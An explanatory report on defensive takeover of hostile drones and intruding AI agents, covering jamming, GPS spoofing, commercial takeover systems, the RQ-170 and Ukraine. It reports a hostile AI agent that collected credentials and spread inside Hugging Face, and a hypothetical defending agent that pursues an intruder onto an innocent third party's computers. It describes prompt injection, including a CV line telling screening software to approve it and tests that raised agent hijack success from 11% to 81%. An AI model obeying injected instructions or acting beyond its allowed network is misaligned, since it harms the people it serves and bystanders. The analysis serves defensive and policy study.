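# Taking Control of a Hostile Drone, Botnet or AI Agent as a Means of Defence

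## What it means to take over someone else's machine

In a takeover, a defender makes another party's machine carry out the defender's commands. Armies and police forces use takeovers against drones, investigators have used them against networks of infected computers, and security researchers have begun to try them on AI programs that break into company networks. A defender can also keep a hostile machine out, switch it off or wreck it, whereas a takeover keeps the machine working under the defender's control.

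The targets are autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that sense, decide and act without a person approving each step. Autonomy comes in degrees. Even when a hobbyist steers a drone by hand, its autopilot keeps it level and selects what to do if the radio signal fails.

Two incidents from 2026 show what a defender may face. Shortly before 22:00 on 27 November, a drone appeared over Cologne/Bonn airport, and all take-offs and landings stopped for about two and a half hours. Neither the airport nor German air traffic control would explain the incident, according to the news agency dpa (*Drohne unterbricht Flugbetrieb in Köln/Bonn*, 2026). In July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an AI agent inside its production systems. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. This one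 got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know which model the agent ran on.

### The control loop and the ways into it

The American National Standards Institute's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that perceive their surroundings, decide, and act towards a goal without constant human involvement. This description fits drones equally well. Adding the operator's orders at the start gives a loop: the system receives orders, senses, decides, acts, and then senses what its action changed.

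A drone gets its orders by radio or from a route loaded before take-off. Its autopilot uses data from a satellite receiver and a camera to decide how to fly, and the motors carry out those decisions. An AI agent gets its orders as a task described in words. The agent reads files, web pages and the output of its last command, and its model picks the next command. A tool runs that command and returns the output as text for the agent to read. An outsider can enter this loop at four places.

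The **command link** is the channel by which an operator sends orders to a machine. A defender can jam it or imitate the operator's commands. Jamming fills the channel with noise so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. For example, a transmitter beside a runway can swamp a drone's control frequency so that the pilot's orders no longer arrive. What the drone does next depends on how its autopilot is configured. It may hover, fly home or land, according to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026). Imitation is more ambitious because the defender sends commands that the drone accepts as its pilot's. The US rule of July 2026 on police action against drones, reproduced by CustomsMobile (2026), puts jamming in one category and "command injection or cyber takeover" in another. Neither method works on a drone flying a stored route with no pilot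 in contact, because there is no live link to jam or imitate.

**The sensors.** Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can lead a drone to compute a position a kilometre from its true one. Forged commands deceive the command link in the same way, but in writing about drones "spoofing" mostly refers to position. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025), a survey written from the drone owner's perspective, lists the effects: the aircraft strays far off its path, enters restricted zones or goes out of control. Some of these effects would make matters worse near an airport.

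A botnet is a network of infected computers that an operator directs from a command server. Aspen Digital's *Understanding Offensive Cyber Action* gives the example of Mirai, malware that searched for internet-connected devices with default passwords, infected them and made them report to the attacker's server. Attackers then used the devices to flood websites with traffic. Whoever controls such a server may control every machine that reports to it, so a single entry can reach thousands of devices. The intruder at Hugging Face also had command servers, but they were hosted on public services and moved automatically, so a defender who seized one would probably not have held anything useful for long.

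Prompt injection means placing text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The Record gives the case of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it, and the software complies. Staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation explain in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that this is possible because an agent generally receives its developer's trusted instructions and the outside data for its task as one combined input. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, arguing that language models inherently do not distinguish instructions from data. It proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider can persuade to misuse its powers.

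Both agencies are concerned with malicious text that reaches honest agents. A company whose files are being read by a hostile agent can use the same weakness, because it controls what those files contain. An AI agent receives its orders and information about its surroundings through the same channel, so one sentence in a file might mislead it or give it a new mission. A false satellite signal can only mislead a drone about where it is.

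### What can happen to the machine

| Outcome | Meaning | The drone over the airport | The AI agent in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | The machine carries out the defender's orders | It lands on a spot the defender chose | It runs the commands the defender wants |
| Diversion | The machine leaves its course or task, but the defender lacks full control of where it ends up | It drifts away from the runway on a false position | It spends hours on worthless files |
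| Disabling | The machine stops, stalls or gives up | It loses its signal and hovers | It loses its stolen passwords and gets no further |
| Destruction | The machine no longer exists in working form | A laser burns through it | The defender wipes the server that holds its programs |

The same method can lead to different outcomes. A jammed drone may hover, which disables it, or fly home, which is closer to diversion and returns any evidence it carries to its owner. Spoofing is often meant to take over a drone but diverts it instead. According to *Intelligent Multimodal Multi-Sensor Fusion-Based UAV Identification, Localization, and Countermeasures* (2025), drones easily detect and discard the false signals now in use, and existing methods struggle to control where a drone lands. The article says that cracking the protocol of the drone's control link gives precise control without affecting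 other devices, but it also describes this technique as emerging, so the comparison may overstate its advantages.

Destroying a program achieves much less than destroying an aircraft, because an operator who loses one copy can start another. Hugging Face rebuilt the computers the intruder had entered, which removed whatever was on them. But the agent system had been working from many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that an operator can create and discard at will.

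### How far the defender reaches

The risk of an action depends heavily on whose machine it touches and where that machine is. At one end of the scale, the defender acts only inside its own property, as when an airport closes a runway or a company replaces its passwords. The company might also set out a decoy, which is a fake file, password or service that no legitimate user has reason to touch, such as a document named like a payroll list that raises an alarm when opened. In the middle, the defender acts on a machine that has entered its property. At the other end, it acts on machines elsewhere, which is where hack-back begins. Hack-back is a victim's action on computers outside its own network, against whoever it believes is attacking. In *Cyber Offense* (2026), the lawyers Raghavan, Engelking and Tang imagine an email company that has mapped a ransomware gang's servers and found a flaw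 through which it could send the victims their decryption keys. They warn that using the flaw could put the company's employees in federal prison.

This report avoids the phrase "active defence" because some people use it for traps inside their own networks and others use it as a euphemism for hacking back (Carnegie Endowment, 2018).

Aspen Digital distinguishes defence from offence mainly by where an action takes effect. An action counts as defence if it takes effect inside the defender's own network, or inside the systems of a third party that has agreed to it, and as offence if it takes effect anywhere else. This distinction works well enough for ordinary computers but fits the two incidents of 2026 badly.

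A drone flying over an airport still belongs to its owner. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), jamming, spoofing or hacking a drone may break US laws on communications, satellites and computer fraud, and bringing one down may break laws that protect aircraft. These laws apply even to police unless Congress has exempted them.

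An intruding AI agent can be inside and outside the defender's network at once. Its commands run on the defender's computers, while the model that chooses them may run on a rented server in another country. An instruction planted in one of the defender's files takes effect on that server. Canary tokens, which are digital tripwires hidden in files, raise the same difficulty. Raghavan and colleagues consider them lawful on the defender's network but legally risky once a stolen file keeps reporting from outside it. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* finds that the main US computer crime law does not necessarily forbid measures that stay entirely within one's own systems, but that disguised tools such as beacons raise open questions. Text that redirects an intruding agent seems at least as hard to classify as acting inside or outside the defender's systems.

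Risk grows along this scale because the defender moves from its own machines to other people's. On its own network, a defender needs nobody else's consent, and its mistakes mostly hurt itself. Outside that network, the computer that appears to be attacking may belong to another victim, because attackers routinely work through hacked company servers, university networks and private devices. A rented cloud server may also share its hardware with unrelated customers, and anyone the defender harms by mistake can sue.

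A command server may be in a foreign country, and its operator may work for that country's government. A defender therefore needs attribution, which means establishing which machine, operator and responsible party are behind an attack. Aspen Digital warns that without it, offensive action can hurt innocent people, escalate a conflict with the wrong adversary or help someone who staged the attack to frame another party. Even a correctly identified adversary may retaliate. Raghavan and colleagues recall that during the disruption of Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation, China-based attackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic and gave up only when they realised whom they were attacking, a deterrent that a private company could not count on.

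### Why defenders want takeover, and what it needs

The appeal of taking over a hostile drone is easiest to see over an airport, where shooting it down would send debris to the ground. The US rule lists falling debris among the dangers officers must weigh, and it forbids any action that creates a greater risk to the public than the drone does. Britta Hale, a cryptographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued in 2022 that defences against drones relied heavily on broadband jamming, high-intensity lasers and other inefficient techniques with further drawbacks. In February 2026 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, closed the airspace around El Paso airport for several hours because another agency had used an anti-drone laser without telling it, according to an Associated Press story carried by 860 AM The Answer (2026). A later review found the lasers safe and such closures unnecessary,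 so the failure to notify the FAA seems to have done more harm than the laser.

A defender who lands the drone intact avoids most of this and keeps the evidence. D-Fend Solutions, which sells takeover equipment, claims in Defense Advancement's *D-Fend Solutions Discusses C-UAS Mitigation for Different Operational Environments* that its method guides drones to a safe landing zone and preserves the information on board. After a night like the one in Cologne, an intact aircraft might at least have given investigators a serial number. US police may use evidence they obtain this way, but may not take over a drone solely to collect it. Evidence matters with AI agents too. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and still could not identify the model. An agent under the defender's control might reveal more about its task and its operator, although its answers might not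 be true.

Taking over a machine can also end the attack. Once a captured drone is on the ground, its attack is over, though its owner can buy another. Taking over an AI agent is less likely to end the attack because the operator may have more copies, which is also why destroying an agent achieves little.

To get any of these benefits, the defender first needs a way in, and methods of getting in stop working over time. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, the strongest existing injection attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that a joint US and British team designed for that model raised the success rate to 81%. A new attack may therefore still work on an agent that resists known ones. But the team knew which model it was attacking and could practise on it, and Hugging Face could have done neither.

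The defender also has to identify the machine correctly, which can be hard even with a physical object. In September 2026 the FAA paused departures at Reagan National Airport in Washington for about 20 minutes after two flight crews reported a drone. It remained unclear whether there was one, according to ABC News' *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026), and the FAA receives more than 100 such reports from around airports every month. On a network, the defender's own tools can misidentify the machine. Raghavan and colleagues describe a defending AI agent that follows an intruder from a hacked server inside the company to computers outside it, and takes action there against an innocent third party.

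Finally, a defender needs permission to take over a machine, and US police must meet several conditions. Before acting, officers must find that the specific drone poses a credible threat, and they must use the least disruptive means that will work. The person who carries out the takeover must hold a certificate for that type of equipment as well as a drone pilot's licence. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) makes clear that the police agency also needs authorisation from the radio regulator if the equipment transmits. Companies have no comparable way to get permission to take over an intruder's machines outside their own networks. Hugging Face needed no permission when it closed the hole, rebuilt its computers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

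## Taking over a drone through its radio link

Most consumer drones receive radio commands from a hand-held controller and send back their position, battery level and often video. A takeover system monitors these signals, identifies the type of drone, and then takes the controller's place. The best-known product is EnforceAir, from D-Fend Solutions. The approach suits ordinary drones over crowded places. It is much less effective against an attacker who expects it, and there is little public evidence of how often it works.

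### From detection to landing

A takeover starts with a receiver that listens for drone signals without transmitting. The drone or its controller has to be transmitting within range, and the receiver has to distinguish its signal from those of nearby phones and Wi-Fi routers. Buck (2025), a pre-sales engineer at D-Fend, claims in *How to Control a Drone and How to Take Control Back* that advanced systems can do this even where many other radios are transmitting.

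The system then compares the signal with a library of known drones. Butterworth-Hayes (2022) explains in *Cyber takeover*, a white paper on which D-Fend cooperated, that a match can reveal the drone's model, its serial number and the position of its pilot. The pilot's position may be more useful than the drone, since police can use it to make an arrest. A match depends on an up-to-date library, but even home-built drones often contain commercial radios that are already in the library.

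Somebody also has to decide whether the drone is a threat. EnforceAir marks approved flights in a different colour on the operator's map, and it can act without waiting for the operator. Officials at the 2026 football World Cup estimated that they had only about 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide, according to *Playbook or Rental*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Next, the system transmits orders in the drone's protocol, the format for messages between controller and drone. If the drone accepts them, the pilot's commands stop having any effect. This works only if the drone cannot tell the system from the pilot's controller. Makers of these systems publish very little about this stage, so outsiders can judge it only by its results.

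Finally, the defender lands the drone at a chosen spot or sends it back to its take-off point. Sending it home still counts as a takeover, because the drone is following the defender's orders. Landing it requires clear ground within reach, enough battery to get there, and control until touchdown. Butterworth-Hayes says an operator gains control of the drone a few seconds after pressing a button, and argues that a system can therefore deal with a swarm one drone at a time. That might work for five drones, but it looks doubtful for fifty arriving within 90 seconds.

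### Compared with jamming and shooting down

Jamming requires far less knowledge of the target, since a jammer needs no library and no command of the drone's protocol. But a stadium is a bad place for jamming because, as CSIS points out, the airwaves there are already full of friendly signals and a jammed drone still has to come down somewhere. Police forces nevertheless use such tools. Kansas City's police had radio guns for the World Cup that disrupt a drone's signals and force it to land, according to Axios' *How law enforcement is stopping drones at the World Cup* (2026).

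Shooting a drone down works whether or not it has a radio link, so it is the fallback against drones that nobody can take over or jam. Falling debris usually rules it out over a crowd. It can also hit something that is not a drone. The laser shot that closed the airspace around El Paso in early 2026 hit a balloon that officials had mistaken for a drug cartel's drone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon and FAA have successful counterdrone laser trial run*. A takeover system could not have made that mistake, because a balloon has no pilot's link to take over. It could still land the wrong drone, but the owner would probably get it back undamaged. The Pentagon and the FAA have since signed an agreement on the use of counter-drone technology inside the country, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April.

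Nets are a less familiar alternative to takeover. One system that US authorities chose for the World Cup, from the company Fortem, sends up an interceptor that fires a tethered net and tows the drone away intact. The defender gets the same undamaged evidence as from a takeover, without needing to understand the drone's radio. However, Butterworth-Hayes notes that nets have a short range and usually allow only one shot.

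### The Naval Postgraduate School trial

The Detachable Drone Hijacker, a device from the US Naval Postgraduate School in California, breaks the connection between a drone and its pilot, leaving the drone's autopilot in control. Despite its name, the device does not take command of the drone. Christian Thiessen, a Marine officer, invented it with Britta Hale, the cryptographer who had criticised the reliance on jamming and lasers. It is a small computer with a wireless card, carried by a friendly drone. It weighs less than half a kilogram, costs $250 and works against drones that communicate over Wi-Fi. Once switched on, it scans for a target and attacks without human help.

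*Asymmetric Advantage* (Schehl, 2026) describes the trial for the Navy. In May 2022, two target drones rose above an airfield at Camp Roberts, California. A drone carrying the device launched an automated attack on one of them, a Parrot Bebop 2, from 1,000 metres away, and the Bebop sank to the ground. The other target, a Skydio 2+, was 1,824 metres away. It lost contact with its ground station and flew back to its starting point.

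Thiessen's own account, in the master's thesis *Redesigning the Counter Unmanned Systems Architecture* (Thiessen, 2022), is more modest. The thesis, finished the following month, reports two air-to-air tests against the same two models, but gives 100 metres as the greatest distance the test site allowed between the device and its target. When the team ran the device from the ground, it stopped a Bebop at 250 metres and could not find one at 400, with trees, buildings and power lines in the way. The two accounts also differ on what the Bebop did in the air-to-air test. In the thesis, it returned to where it had last had contact and landed.

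Neither source explains the difference, but the longer distances may come from a separate flight or from measuring to a ground station instead of the target. The thesis is more credible because it reports its measurements for each test, including a failure.

In one ground test, the team flew a Bebop towards a building from 250 metres away at 15 kilometres an hour. The device found the drone and cut its connection in less than ten seconds. The Bebop stopped 80 metres short of its destination, hovered, flew back and landed. Its battery fell from 99% to 5% over the two minutes of the attack, as it hovered and tried to reconnect. The attack disabled the drone and then diverted it, but the Bebop's own software determined where it went. A drone set to continue after losing contact would have kept flying towards the building.

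The team's operator also lost the remote connection to the device while an attack was running. Thiessen treats this as an obstacle to troubleshooting and suggests a separate radio to fix it. The problem seems more serious, because a machine that selects its own targets should have an operator who can call it off.

The inventors received a patent in May 2025, and in March 2026 a company named America First Defense obtained a licence to develop and sell the device. Schehl reports no flight trials after 2022. Thiessen now hopes that such technology will help against weapons like the Iranian Shahed attack drone, but two tests against consumer drones on Wi-Fi are little evidence that it will.

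### What the evidence for EnforceAir amounts to

D-Fend claims that its EnforceAir system does take command of the drone. Motorola Solutions (2026) cited thousands of deployments in more than 30 countries when it announced in June 2026 that it would buy D-Fend. The companies are the only source for these figures. The figures also don't measure takeovers, since a system counts as deployed even if it never transmits. Neither D-Fend nor any government or airport appears to have published the share of attempted takeovers that end with the drone landing at the chosen spot.

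Butterworth-Hayes gives the most favourable eyewitness account. He attended a trial of takeover systems in which an independent operator flew a wide range of aircraft at different heights and speeds against fixed and moving defences. He writes that every drone stopped, then either landed on the selected site or returned to its pilot. He does not say how many drones flew, which models they were or how far away they were. He also warns that most of the more than 300 counter-drone systems on the market do not do what their promoters claim, and that buyers should test them in the field against the threats they expect.

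The FAA has done the largest independent test of this kind. *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024) summarises the programme, which made 14,772 flights with 42 drones at five airports, including Seattle. The FAA evaluated 21 technologies for detecting drones and nine for stopping them, including takeover. Its 62% success rate for detection implies that 13 of those 21 technologies completed the programme, but only three of the nine for stopping drones did. The FAA dropped six vendors, four of which made equipment for stopping drones, and lists "RF and performance" (RF stands for radio frequency) as the main reasons.

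The one-in-three figure is the share of products that reached the end of the programme, not the chance of stopping a drone. The products' performance against drones was still being analysed when the FAA official in charge spoke publicly about the tests, according to Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results*. Lyons and Patterson do not name the three products that finished. One may be the Dronebuster, a hand-held jammer, since its maker Flex Force (2023) announced that it was the first such system to complete the programme's third phase. If so, at most two of the three work by taking over the drone.

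D-Fend took part in the programme and has publicised its participation. According to a statement carried by DroneLife (2023), EnforceAir's progress from one test airport to a second showed that the product "performs as advertised". Lyons and Patterson, however, stress that the FAA was not choosing a best product or issuing any approval. In a later press release, D-Fend Solutions quotes the FAA on EnforceAir2, the newer version. The FAA comments on the system's ability to detect, track and identify drones, and confirms that it does not interfere with airport operations, which matters because an airport could not use a system that disturbed its navigation aids. The FAA does not say in the quotation how often EnforceAir2 gained control of a drone.

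In November 2024, D-Fend announced an agreement with a US Navy research centre to test EnforceAir at government and commercial airports, as McNabb (2024) reported in *D-Fend Solutions Partners with Naval Surface Warfare Center for Counter-Drone Technology Testing*. No results seem to be public. At an air force base in Florida in July 2026, the US Transportation Security Administration tested several systems for stopping drones while FAA staff watched, according to the FAA's *TSA cUAS Testing Support* (2026).

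Officials have not disclosed how they stopped drones at that summer's World Cup, which should have been the best source of real-world figures. *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026) reports that the FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the no-drone zones around the venues. D-Fend Solutions (2026) states that agencies used EnforceAir extensively in the host cities. Sentrycs, a rival that also lands drones through their control link, had a role too, according to its owner Ondas (2026). The official totals also mix different things. *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) gives more than 700 seizures, and in the same release the FBI's director describes all of them as drones that "we took down".

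Earlier figures make that description doubtful. In early July, DroneDJ's *1,100 drones challenge FIFA World Cup security, 500 already seized* (2026) reported more than 500 seizures but only a little over 300 drones that the authorities had "mitigated" without force. Officers therefore probably seized many drones by finding the pilot. Those seizures are a success for detection, and possibly for EnforceAir's ability to locate pilots, but not for takeover. Nearly all the confiscated aircraft were also ordinary hobby drones, whose owners were not trying to resist countermeasures.

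### What defeats it

A drone can resist takeover if its radio link uses encryption and authentication. Encryption scrambles messages so that nobody without the key can read them. Authentication lets the drone check that an order comes from its own controller. Authentication is the bigger obstacle, because a defender may be able to influence the drone without reading the pilot's messages, but cannot make it land in a chosen place if it rejects the defender's orders.

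In the Naval Postgraduate School tests, both target drones used encrypted Wi-Fi, but the device still disconnected them because it did not need them to accept a command. A defender may therefore be able to disable a drone with a well-protected link but not command it. How EnforceAir handles such links is not publicly known. Butterworth-Hayes answers four common objections to takeover, but encryption is not one of them.

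Unfamiliar radios cause trouble earlier, when the system tries to recognise the drone. In 2022 Butterworth-Hayes played this down, writing that home builders use standard parts and that usually only states build drones with entirely new hardware and software. But in 2025 D-Fend's Buck wrote that hostile operators no longer rely on off-the-shelf drones and basic manual control. Buck has a reason to stress this, since D-Fend sells the updates that keep a library current.

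Small Wars Journal relays a warning about drones controlled over mobile-phone networks, which could let an operator overseas steer an aircraft above an American city. A receiver beside a stadium might not be able to distinguish such a drone from the tens of thousands of phones nearby. Finding the pilot would not help either if the pilot is in another country.

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it as it flies, and its commands and video travel through the cable. Because there is no radio link, a takeover system has no signals to intercept or imitate, and jamming can't disrupt the drone's control. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, but Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used these drones extensively because jamming had made radio control so unreliable at the front.

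Some drones fly without any link, following a stored route or steering by camera. Butterworth-Hayes contends that even these usually transmit some data about their flight, which a takeover system can detect "and overcome". Detection is plausible, but the system could take over only drones that keep a receiver switched on, because the others cannot receive its orders. According to the white paper itself, a takeover system would neither detect nor stop a state-built drone on a fully autonomous mission. A defender would need radar or cameras to find it, and then a net, a gun or perhaps a false satellite signal to stop it.

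### Whether takeover is losing ground

There seems to be no public count of how many hostile drones in 2026 use authenticated links, cables or no link at all. The numbers surely vary by place. Cable-controlled drones are routine on the Ukrainian front, while the World Cup seizures suggest that they are rare over American stadiums, where most intruders are hobbyists who did not check the rules. These figures are biased, however, because a defence that relies mainly on radio receivers will count few drones that do not transmit.

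Takeover is gaining ground commercially. Motorola Solutions completed its $1.5 billion purchase of D-Fend in August 2026, having earlier said that D-Fend's revenue had grown by over 50% a year for the past three years and was expected to reach $185 million in 2026. Those sales are evidence that police forces and other buyers want a tool that works without debris or jamming, but not that it works against a determined attacker. CSIS observed during the World Cup that the US defences at the tournament had so far faced only hobbyists.

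D-Fend's products have begun to rely on more than the radio link. According to Defense Advancement, EnforceAir PLUS, which the company demonstrated in Britain, adds radar and optional sensors from other makers. *There's No Silver Counter-Drone Bullet*, an Autonomy Global article that promotes EnforceAir, presents takeover as the foundation of a layered defence and no longer as a complete defence. This is a sensible position and an admission that takeover will not stop every drone.

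Takeover is probably becoming more common against careless pilots but less reliable against dangerous ones. It was not tested in the most serious drone case of the World Cup summer. In June 2026, US prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over a martial arts event at the White House. According to Small Wars Journal, investigators made their breakthrough only after a parent tipped them off.

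## Misleading a machine about where it is

A drone on a stored route needs no orders in flight, but it still has to determine its position, which most drones do with signals from navigation satellites. A defender who imitates those signals, a technique called spoofing, can change where the drone flies without interfering with its command link. Ukraine has sent Russian attack drones into Belarus this way. There is much less evidence that anyone has used spoofing to land a hostile aircraft on a chosen spot.

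### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite of the American GPS, or of Europe's Galileo, broadcasts its own position and the exact time at which the signal left it. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, which gives the range to that satellite. The receiver's cheap clock is always slightly wrong, so all its ranges are off by the same amount. Leaving out small corrections, such as the one for the atmosphere, the standard equation for satellite *i* is:

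ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured range, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. The four unknowns are x, y, z and b, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Light travels about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds. If a false signal makes the travel time from one satellite look 100 nanoseconds longer, the receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by about 30 metres. It then calculates a different position, and the calculation itself does not reveal that an input was false.

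Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground, so a stronger false signal can easily overpower them, as *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) explains. Civil GPS signals also carry no encryption or authentication, while military signals are encrypted, which makes them far harder to forge.

Spoofing lets a defender steer a drone indirectly, without sending it commands. If false signals make a hovering drone compute that it has drifted north, its autopilot flies south to correct the supposed error.

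### The Texas tests

Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas tried this on a flying drone on 19 June 2012, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them on condition that they supply the target drone. They chose a Hornet Mini, a small helicopter drone used by police forces that cost about $80,000. Its navigation system combined satellite data with readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors.

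*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how a hilltop transmitter about 620 metres from a hovering drone sent false signals that captured its satellite receiver at once. The team then simulated an upward drift, and the autopilot responded by descending. WNCG, a university wireless research group, reports in *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012) that a safety pilot took manual control just before the drone would have hit the ground.

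The team showed control in all three dimensions across its White Sands test and a rehearsal on campus combined. Shepard and colleagues call this control "short-term" but give no duration. It also needed a person standing by to rescue the aircraft, and a defender facing a hostile drone would not have someone in that role.

Shepard and colleagues explain why controlling a drone precisely is much harder than capturing its receiver. An autopilot normally holds a drone steady by comparing where it is with where it should be. Spoofing breaks that loop, and the person running the transmitter has to replace it. That person must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, predict how its autopilot will react, and estimate where it is trying to go. The Texas team owned the drone and had told it to hover, so it already knew where the drone was trying to go. The researchers conclude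 that making a drone spin out of control and crash is not difficult, while fine control "certainly is".

The drone's maker, Adaptive Flight, was more cautious about the result. Its notice, carried in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), describes a takeover of an unprotected aircraft in ideal conditions. Shepard and colleagues stress that the Hornet was in the configuration sold to customers. Both descriptions can be true, and together they suggest that customers were buying an unprotected aircraft.

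The team's later paper, *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), gives a more precise definition of capture, under which a drone is captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and speed. This is a weaker condition than takeover as this report defines it, because the spoofer controls what the drone computes and only indirectly influences what it does. In the team's field test, capture led to "rudimentary control" and then to unrecoverable navigation errors that caused the aircraft to crash.

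Ten years after White Sands, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* tested newer, popular drones from DJI and Autel in a closed chamber and found them still vulnerable. Complete control of their speed and direction required carefully adjusting the false signals in real time. Outdoors, a defender would also have to track the drone accurately enough to make those adjustments.

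### Iran and the RQ-170

The Texas team had become interested in drones because of an incident in Iran. On 4 December 2011, Iran's military announced that it had shot down an American reconnaissance drone in the east of the country (Dawn, 2011). The aircraft was an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth drone on a CIA mission, and Iranian state television soon showed it almost intact.

An unnamed Iranian engineer then gave a different explanation in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer said that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They had then fed it false satellite coordinates, and it landed in Iran at what it computed to be its base in Afghanistan. According to the engineer, the landing damaged the drone's underside, which Iran covered with banners on television, because the two places differed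 in altitude by a few metres.

American officials rejected all of this. A Pentagon spokesman said there was no indication of "hostile activity of any kind", according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). Good Morning America reported that the drone had malfunctioned over western Afghanistan, glided into Iran and not landed intact. A senior official told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous".

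The RQ-170's failure to return is weaker evidence for the American account than it looks. The aircraft was programmed to fly home if it lost its link, so to people who knew it, this failure suggested a serious malfunction. But a drone flying home on a false position would also have failed to arrive, and the engineer claimed to have exploited exactly this homing behaviour.

A better objection is that the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which is why Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". They also note that some experts had suggested the drone might have been programmed to fall back on civil signals if someone jammed the military ones. Whether the RQ-170 had such a fallback is not public. Iran would also have had to find a stealth aircraft, which Dennis Gormley, an expert on unmanned aircraft, thought implausible given Iran's air defences.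 He was one of several specialists interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, most of whom thought a mechanical failure and a rough landing more likely.

One difficulty with the malfunction theory is how far the drone got. The engineer said it landed at Kashmar, about 225 kilometres inside Iran. If the engine had failed at the border at 50,000 feet, the altitude industry insiders gave, the drone would have had to glide roughly 15 metres forward for every metre it sank. This is possible, since an airliner has a similar glide ratio, and the malfunction may not have stopped the engine.

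Neither government seems to have published flight data that would settle the matter. Both had obvious reasons for their positions, Iran to boast and the United States to deny, and the only detailed account of the capture comes from one anonymous source. Spoofing is possible but unproven, and the encrypted signals make a malfunction the more likely explanation. The RQ-170 is therefore poor evidence that a defender can land a military drone by spoofing, although people often cite it for that.

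### Ukraine's false signals

The evidence from Ukraine comes from use in war. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that carry a warhead to stored coordinates, and with cheaper accompanying decoys. According to Kyiv Post, Valerii Zaluzhny, then Ukraine's top general, wrote of a system called Pokrova that could replace satellite navigation signals with false ones across most of the country. The military does not say where or how it uses the system.

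*Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) gives the clearest figures on drones that the Ukrainian Air Force used to list as "lost", meaning that nobody shot them down but they did not reach their targets. It listed 23 of 105 drones (22%) this way on 2 October 2024 and 50 of 110 (45%) on the night of 1 December. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, attributed the rise to Ukrainian electronic warfare (Ukrinform, *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*, 2024). For an attack in late November, Ukraine reported 95 drones diverted and 76 shot down (C-UAS Hub, *Ukraine using spoofing technology to divert Russian Shahed drones into Belarus*).

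The Air Force still listed lost drones separately in early 2025, and for the attack of 23 February it reported 119 lost out of 267, again about 45%. All these counts probably overstate what spoofing achieved. Some drones fail on their own, at a normal rate of 4% according to Kyiv Post. Jamming also sends drones astray, and the Air Force did not separate its effects from those of spoofing. The totals also include decoys, which have no target for spoofing to divert them from. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) puts decoys at about 40% of the 5,131 Shahed-type drones that Russia launched that month.

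By then the Air Force had stopped giving a separate figure. Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) reports an attack that month by 466 Shaheds and decoys, of which Ukraine said it had shot down or suppressed 417. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 417 flew off course and how many were shot down by guns and missiles.

The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, counts drones that enter Belarus, which provides a check on the official numbers. It recorded 9 in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones in November, so about 6% entered Belarus. The group surely missed some, and others must have come down in Ukraine or Russia, but 6% is far below 45%. Of the 95 drones diverted in the November attack, the group saw at least 17 cross the border.

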